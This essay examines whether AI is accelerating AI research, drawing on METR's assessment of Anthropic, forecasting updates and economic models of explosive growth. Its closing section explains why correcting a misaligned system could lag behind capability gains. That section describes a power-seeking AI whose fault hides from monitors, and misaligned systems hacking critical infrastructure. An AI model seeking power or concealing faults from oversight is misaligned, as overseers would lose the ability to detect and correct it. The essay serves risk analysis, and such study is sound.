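METR's time horizon was for some time the clearest measure of how much AI systems could do on their own. At a 50% success rate, it rose from about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR then put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR would need longer tasks to tell whether a model that completes nearly all the available ones has a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

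Forecasters have tried to fill the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a gain of about five points on the index has corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

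Naam thinks such estimates bear little relation to real research. OpenAI and Google have both published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. Naam calculates from these data that the success rate falls to 80% at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own by adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the AI's tools. Extrapolating from the capabilities index gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

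Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would still leave a gap of more than threefold at OpenAI. The benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work, since METR has to judge success mechanically.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If real tasks followed the same trend as the benchmarks, AI systems would close it in about ten months, assuming five index points per doubling and the pace METR found at Anthropic. Naam's more important claim is that real tasks do not follow that trend. From June to October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. However, researchers may have given the models harder tasks of the same length as the models improved, so the success rate would understate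 the progress.

Short horizons still allow a large speed-up. A researcher who has to correct an agent every 15 minutes can get far more done than one who works alone. But short horizons are evidence against the idea that AI systems are about to run research on their own.

### How much more people get done

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

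METR (2026) calculated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise a researcher's total output if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In the simplest model, output is the product of coding and all other work, each raised to the power of its share of working time before AI. If coding took half of that time, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other standard models also give more than 2. But if eight times as much code were worth only four times the original amount, the same formula would give exactly 2.

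People who estimate their own gains give higher numbers. The Decoder reports that in March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees put their output with Mythos Preview at a median of four times normal, which the company considered somewhat too high. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by autumn, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, about double the gain employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack.

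METR has several reasons to distrust such answers. Respondents to its own survey (METR, 2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, probably because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) also reviewed the case Anthropic made in February that the risks were low, and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

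A controlled trial would give better evidence, but METR's has stopped working well. METR (2026) asked software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. A growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of the developers who benefit most from AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task took. METR thought developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

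Even a correct productivity figure would not measure the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It understands the AI Futures Project's model to require them to work about eight times as fast. If either estimate is roughly right, a true twelvefold gain in productivity would have more than doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

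### How much faster the models improve

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A fuller, private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

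METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The investigators held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

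METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

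The estimate depends on METR's choices in the analysis. Other choices, including how to estimate the difficulty of the test questions, gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

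The acceleration is clearest in models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration factor to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic publication. Three of these unreleased models finished training between July and October.

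A new technique can make scores rise faster even if people do all the research, so a faster rise alone is not enough to show that AI caused it. Epoch AI had already found accelerations in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounted for most of the additional speed, perhaps 80%.

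METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. The two claims are partly compatible, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and chips for experiments. But they differ on how much of the acceleration could be due to AI.

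If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If METR's lower factor of 1.4 is right, the same share gives about 1.3. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Whether the result is well above that range or at the top of it depends largely on whether Anthropic's older scores are comparable with its new ones.

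METR lists possible errors in both directions. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers a program or a language model can check, so progress on messier work may be slower. But some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects had grown.

METR also looked for obstacles that would stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, and found no sign of a serious one in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. Compute for experiments had looked like the most serious obstacle to a software-driven intelligence explosion. However, METR changed its view of the obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

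Outsiders cannot check this part of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints an explanation from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but says the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

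### What the November evidence changed

METR's report does not overturn the earlier findings, although many readers treated it as if it did. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI had sped up its research, whereas METR's factor of two covers the acceleration from all causes. METR's guess about AI's share puts AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7, so on METR's central figures AI had not doubled the pace by itself. Nevertheless, the public wording in August was more reassuring than the private estimate justified. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

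The report also fits the evidence that AI systems still need a lot of human help, such as the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues and the frequent interventions at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, not by working independently, although there were signs that independent work would soon play a larger role. In McCandlish's summary, METR's view was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

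A doubled pace also doesn't mean that progress has become self-sustaining in the sense Cunningham and colleagues use, because Anthropic's inputs were growing at the same time. They estimate that research productivity rises 9% per index point, so it would double about every eight points, or a little over three months if the index rises 29 points a year. At the 15% needed for self-sustaining progress, it would double every five points, or about two months. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling over "a few months", which looks closer to the 9% estimate. The comparison is rough because it mixes two versions of the index and relies on self-reports. The AI Futures Project has since concluded that the gain per point must have risen recently, as Cunningham and colleagues suspected.

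There is now more evidence that AI can make a large difference to research before it replaces researchers. If METR is right, the pace at one company has already roughly doubled while people are still in charge, so the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example could start from a higher speed.

### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which automated research leads to an intelligence explosion in 2027. The group originally predicted the arrival of an Automated Coder, AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The group updates its forecasts every few months, and each update in 2026 moved them earlier.

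| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier overall. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median for it is about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

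The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The last two rows use a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, the group forecast an earlier date for AI replacing researchers than Kokotajlo had forecast in April for AI replacing programmers.

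In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that their original model relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They came to prefer the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. They estimate how long the additional speed (the speed-up minus one) takes to double, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. For example, an engineer whose speed-up has gone from 1.5 to 2 has doubled the additional speed once, from 0.5 to 1.

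Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* mostly in response to METR. They take AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and compare several ways of extrapolating from that figure.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
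| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research productivity per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-driven explosion | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

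Several of the methods use the same few months of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The result in the last row is the most fragile. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Either the model or the observation may be wrong, especially since METR's own estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9. Lifland and colleagues find that the date moves later if they also require the model to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May. They warn that their hurried analysis may contain errors, but doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

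They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If a Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in mid-2027 and these systems followed by the end of the year, the takeoff between the two would last about six months. All these dates assume that companies do not deliberately slow down.

Others changed their forecasts less. In a later post, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people overreacted to a report that confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

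The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much later dates. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, in 2047. The panel's definition required AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. That is much more than automating AI research, but it is close to the milestone for which the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, so the definitions cannot explain a difference of two decades. The panel answered before METR's report, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

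People can take the danger seriously without accepting the early dates. Of the 25 AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

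## From faster research to faster economic growth

A Superhuman AI Researcher would change AI companies first. Economists disagree widely about how much and how soon the rest of the economy would change. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) collects some of their predictions. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI might add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years. The investment manager ARK Invest considers growth of 7% a year plausible, and Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% once certain preconditions are met.

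Explosive growth is economic growth about ten times faster than in recent decades, which most authors take to mean 30% a year or more. It would require research and production to speed each other up.

### How growth can feed on itself

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, starts from two historical facts that seem to conflict. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but the growth of world output has accelerated significantly over the last 10,000 years. Davidson's explanation is that for most of that time labour, capital and technology were all "accumulable", meaning that higher output increased the stock of each. As in Karnofsky's account, labour stopped being accumulable when getting richer no longer led societies to have more children.

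AI that can replace workers would make labour accumulable again, because a company can buy more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show what follows with two equations, which in the notation used earlier for AI software are:

Y = A · K^a

growth rate of A = A^(−β) · I^λ

Y is output, A is the level of technology across the whole economy, and K is capital, which now includes the AI systems and robots that do the work. The exponent a measures how much output rises when capital rises. The second equation is the same as the one for AI software, except that the resources spent on research (I) replace research labour. As before, the returns to research effort, r, are λ/β.

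Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its spending on research. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^a. The extra research can raise technology by a factor of 2^r before ideas become so hard to find that progress drops back to its old rate. Together they multiply output by 2^(a+r). If a + r is greater than 1, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, which pays for an even larger increase in inputs, so growth keeps accelerating.

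Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, far below most estimates for AI software, so research alone would not cause an explosion. But a second factory with the same machines and robots should produce as much as the first, which suggests a is close to 1 in a fully automated economy. Doubling the inputs would then multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. Growth would accelerate for any value of a above 0.68.

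The same calculation explains why growth does not explode today. If labour accounts for 70% of production, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume elsewhere in their review, a is only 0.3. Doubling the machines without adding people then multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Further investment alone soon adds too little output to be worthwhile, and the number of human researchers limits how fast new ideas can offset these diminishing returns.

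This theory fits the historical record fairly well. For example, it implies that the fastest sustained economic growth should roughly match the fastest population growth, around 3% a year, which agrees with the data. But Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the data on the distant past are open to dispute, and that some economists think institutions matter more than the size of the workforce. If those economists are right, adding billions of AI workers to today's institutions might raise growth less than the equations imply.

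Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth might not need new ideas. In a second model, technology stays the same and the economy invests in more AI workers and machines. With the US capital stock and labour force as inputs, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 · s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They put this cost at $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, the economy would need to save about 20% of its output to grow this fast, which is a normal saving rate for a Western country.

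The $15,000 estimate is the weak point of this argument. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing power as a brain, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. But the calculation is pessimistic in assuming that chips never get cheaper.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will occur this century. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

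### How much work AI would have to take over

Both of those models assume AI can replace workers almost everywhere. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask how much automation would be enough for explosive growth. Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI systems help improve software, chips and other technology, which makes further research more productive. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research and chips. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

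*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary by the same four economists, expresses the condition in money. Each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually bring back more than a dollar of output. Checking this requires knowing what share of income goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in each field of technology, and what share of the tasks in each sector AI can do.

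If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. The threshold is so low partly because the difficulty of finding ideas for better chips has risen much more slowly than the difficulty of finding ideas in other fields. Chip research is therefore unusually productive, and better chips let each dollar buy more AI labour. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else.

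Neither figure is a forecast. The 13% comes from a version of the model in which extra work on one task can always make up for slow progress on another, so nothing becomes a bottleneck. An economy just past the threshold might also need many decades before growth became dramatic. The six-year figure is open to Ord's objection that recent economic models make this kind of growth look easier to achieve than it is, since it would require infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. That objection is stronger for the whole economy than for software, because a round that includes building a chip factory takes years.

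Growth also depends on which work AI takes over. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic literature on full automation, conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it by itself. Karnofsky's PASTA automates research, so its effect on growth depends on how quickly the technology it develops can replace people in factories and on building sites.

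### How fast robots and factories could double

The most detailed estimate for the physical economy comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost, but that nobody invents anything else. He argues that such an AI could also do physical work. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but have mostly lacked the ability to see and think. People have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures under water and perform surgery, so a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it.

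Robots would also be cheap. According to Binder, a humanoid robot needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars in mass production. If a robot cost $30,000 and replaced labor costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work. This estimate excludes repairs, electricity and the AI that controls the robot, but even if those costs tripled the time, it would be only about four months.

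To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record how much each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making aluminium, for example, takes ore, electricity and machinery, and making the machinery takes aluminium. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together without running short of inputs.

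He finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the result would hardly change, because they make up a small part of total output. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be pointless without extra people to work in them. An automated economy could reinvest far more, and even if it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

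The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, as Davidson notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). The table compares that pace with the usual threshold for explosive growth and with Binder's yearly doubling. Each year multiplies output by one plus the growth rate, so after three years of 30% growth, a starting output of 100 becomes 100 · 1.3³, or about 220.

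| Annual growth | Output after three years (start = 100) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 109 | 23 years |
| 30% | 220 | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 800 | 1 year |

Most people would barely notice three years of 3% annual growth. An economy growing 100% a year would be eight times as large after three years, and seven-eighths of its output would come from capacity that had not existed at the start.

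However, the last row describes an economy that already consists mainly of robots and automated factories. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy and found that growth would start much more slowly, because robots and the machine tools for building them are scarce. Investors would compete for equipment and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories than before. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, growing by an average of 19% a year, and then double again in another two. For at least the first few years after human-level AI arrives, annual growth in physical output would stay below the 30% threshold.

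Binder's figures measure physical output, which can grow at a very different rate from gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size. GDP weights goods by their prices, and robot-made goods would become very cheap. If people spent most of their money on things that stayed expensive, an economy could double its output of steel and machinery every year while its GDP grew much more slowly.

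### Essential tasks that stay slow

Growth economists' main objection is that automating most tasks achieves little while a few essential ones, which Charles Jones of Stanford calls "weak links", stay slow. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

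Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already built this idea into a model of AI and growth. They showed that growth could remain limited even when machines did nearly everything, but could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. But this improvement would have raised productivity little without further automation. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

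Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes do not become infinite until around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates for decades because automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, but it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

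They describe their numbers as preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". A larger problem is that they calibrate even the faster projection on a period in which engineers had to develop new machines or software for each kind of task, whereas an AI system that could do any remote job would take over thousands of tasks at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. But the two groups also disagree about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's low forecast is an extreme example because it essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. Binder complains that this is an easy way to get a small effect, though he attributes the calculation he criticizes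 only to a Nobel laureate.

Output could also grow a lot before weak links stopped it. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. If everybody moved to that task, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. In practice, many people would need retraining, and some might never be able to do the work. He adds that automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters would not affect how fast factories could multiply. Weak links in services could therefore hold down GDP while the output of machinery, including weapons, grew very fast.

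Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter in the economics of AI, but think that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them. Their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore mostly about how fast AI will take over further tasks, and data from before 2026 are a poor guide to that.

### What happened to the extra code

Software offers an early test because AI has greatly increased output at one stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI tool use, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

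Developers with AI tools produced 2.8 times as much coding activity, but much less of this increase reached users. MIT Sloan reports that these developers started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no rise in overall app use.

They attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means more AI work does little to make up for a shortage of human work. With this value instead of 0.61, Tadepalli's limit for a company that has automated 90% of its research would fall from about 370 times the original output to about 22 times. The comparison is only illustrative, since developing apps is not AI research, but it shows how much the limit depends on the elasticity,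 which nobody has measured for most of the economy.

The study is good evidence that weak links limit output when people still have to review, test and publish what AI writes. It is weaker evidence about a company in which AI does those jobs too. App usage is also a demanding test, because people have limited time to use apps, however many good ones appear.

### Slow adoption

Even a technology that works can take a long time to spread. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will unfold over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work to suit the motors.

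Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A firm can hire an engineer without redesigning its factory, and the same would be true of an AI system that could learn the job as a person does. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

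That reply is convincing for remote work that firms already know how to hand to a contractor, but less so for work in a hospital or a bank, where somebody has to be legally responsible for mistakes. Binder is also asking a different question from Narayanan and Kapoor. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. But for people trying to correct a misaligned system, a few extra years between its development and its spread through the economy could determine whether they have time to fix it.

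### Regulation and energy

Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting the development or use of AI, but only if countries coordinate worldwide and keep doing so. Better algorithms and chips make a given AI system cheaper to train each year, so more and more companies and countries would have to comply. Binder similarly argues that if one American state banned robots, factories would go to another state, and that a country that allowed robots would become vastly richer within a few years.

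These arguments are about whether regulation could stop an industrial explosion permanently. Regulation that fails to do that can still cause a long delay, for instance by making a company wait several years for permission to build a power station. Binder himself expects regulation to slow deployment. States also do not always pursue every source of wealth. A government that feared losing control of an automated economy might prefer to stay poorer, at least until a rival went ahead.

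Energy is less likely to set a permanent limit. Binder calculates that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas could supply growth for far longer, but burning them would severely harm the climate. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double about every two years instead of every year. Minerals would hardly slow it down, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and even much higher ore costs would have little effect on the total. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise objections of this kind rarely calculate how much growth the shortage would still allow. They nevertheless list energy and land among the reasons not to be confident that explosive growth will happen.

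In the short run, energy matters more. Electricity generation is already a large industry that needs a lot of equipment, which is why Binder puts its doubling time at four years even in a boom. AI companies could outbid other users for much of the existing supply, but factories, robots and data centres could not all expand quickly at the same time.

### Fast laboratories in a slow economy

Nearly all of these obstacles slow the economy more than they slow AI research. Software improvements need no new factories, and a company that uses its own systems internally does not have to wait for customers or for a licence to sell them. AI capability could therefore increase sharply inside laboratories well before economic growth accelerates.

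In Chan and colleagues' example, a tenfold speed-up takes 17 months. An economy growing at 3% a year would grow by only about 4% in that time. Even if an industrial boom started on the first day, electricity generation would grow by less than 30% at the average pace in Binder's model. The boom would probably start later, because his model begins with AI that can do all human cognitive work, while automating AI research requires only part of it.

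A smaller gap of this kind may already exist. METR thinks the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, while the marketplace data that Demirer and colleagues published in May showed no increase in app use. These findings are consistent with research speeding up more than the economy, but they don't prove it, because they measure different things over different periods.

Economic statistics would be a poor warning sign if a few companies were running AI systems far more capable than anything on sale, because output, employment and prices could still look normal. Chan and colleagues warn that capabilities could grow far beyond what society can keep up with. People who saw few effects in daily life would also have little reason to prepare quickly.

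The slow economy would offer some protection. A misaligned system that appeared this early would have few robots to use, and it would depend on people to run the power stations and make the chips. But Jones points out that weak links can increase the danger even as they delay the benefits. If every part of a process is essential, damage to one part can stop all of it. He gives the example of a bad actor using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. A misaligned system with the same skills could do the same damage without being asked to and without any new factories.

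## Why correcting misaligned objectives could take too long

Suppose a company's most capable AI system is pursuing the wrong objective. Programmers can usually trace an ordinary bug to the code that causes it, but no line of code contains a trained system's objective. The company would have to notice the fault, find its cause, devise a fix, retrain the system, check that the fix holds and replace the copies in use. The correction time covers all six steps, and AI could shorten some of them much more than others.

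### What each step takes

AI monitors can check another system's work almost as fast as it appears, so people may learn of visible misbehaviour within minutes. But some faults show only in particular situations. In Karnofsky's example, a system that seeks electric power would look normal as long as doing its job well also brought it more power. AI could help by devising tests in which doing the job well doesn't bring more power, but adding monitors without such tests wouldn't expose the fault.

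Lermen (2026) points out in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that detecting misaligned behaviour does not show how to understand or solve the underlying problem. To find the cause, AI systems could search millions of records for similar behaviour, or train small models with and without a suspicious batch of data.

AI has made its most visible difference in devising fixes. AI agents can now find promising remedies within hours for faults that researchers can already measure, but when a fault is new, somebody first has to work out what to measure.

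Retraining can be quick if the finished model needs only a little extra training. If the fault comes from the original training, the company may have to train a new model from scratch, which would take three months or more. Better algorithms can shorten a training run, but adding researchers cannot make the same chips calculate faster.

Checking that a correction works may be the hardest step to speed up. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) warns that harder failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Researchers can run tests in parallel, and a faster model finishes a day's work sooner, but a test that involves people or machinery can go only as fast as they do.

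A company can quickly switch its own servers to a corrected model, but customers who have built the old model into their products need time to test the new one. If others have copied the old model, nobody can recall those copies.

### Six months at the start and six months at the end

In Chan and colleagues' 17-month schedule, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the systems could change a lot during a correction.

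If a correction takes six months and begins on the first day, software quality doubles about 1.4 times before the fix is ready, because that period covers the first doubling and 1.5 months of the second, which takes 3.4 months. If the correction instead fills the last six months of the schedule, quality doubles about 5.6 times, because that period covers the last five doublings and about two-thirds of the one before them. By the time the fix is ready, software quality is then roughly fifty times (2^5.6) what it was when work on the fix began.

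| Correction time | Doublings if it begins on day one | Rise in software quality | Doublings if it ends in month 17 | Rise in software quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.05 | 1.03-fold | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 1 month | 0.2 | 1.1-fold | 1.7 | 3.3-fold |
| 3 months | 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 3.8 | 14-fold |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.6-fold | 5.6 | 50-fold |

These figures are calculated from the 17-month schedule and are not a forecast. They depend on all of the schedule's assumptions, and also assume that the company keeps developing at full speed while it works on the fix. If the first doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, the rise during a six-month correction at the end would be 14-fold instead of 50-fold.

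A fiftyfold rise in software quality does not make a fault fifty times as dangerous, since it could simply mean that the same chips run fifty times as many copies. A good fix might carry over to the newer system with little extra work, but if it doesn't, the company will have to start the correction again on a system that is changing even faster.

The table also assumes that a correction takes as long at the end of the schedule as at the start. This is probably too pessimistic, because AI systems that speed up the rest of AI research should speed up some of the correction too. But to stay within 1.4 doublings at the end of the schedule, the company would have to cut its correction time from six months to a little over three weeks.

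That would be difficult if even part of the work could not be sped up. Suppose three of the six months are research, which AI makes ten times as fast, and the other three are checks that nobody can hurry. The correction then takes 3.3 months, and if it ends in month 17, software quality still rises about 16-fold in that time. Making the research instantaneous would only reduce this to 14-fold.

Correction falls behind capability research mainly because it requires steps that capability research can skip, such as checking the corrected system thoroughly enough for people to trust it. Long training runs would add less to the gap, because new systems also have to wait for them.

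### More work than people can read

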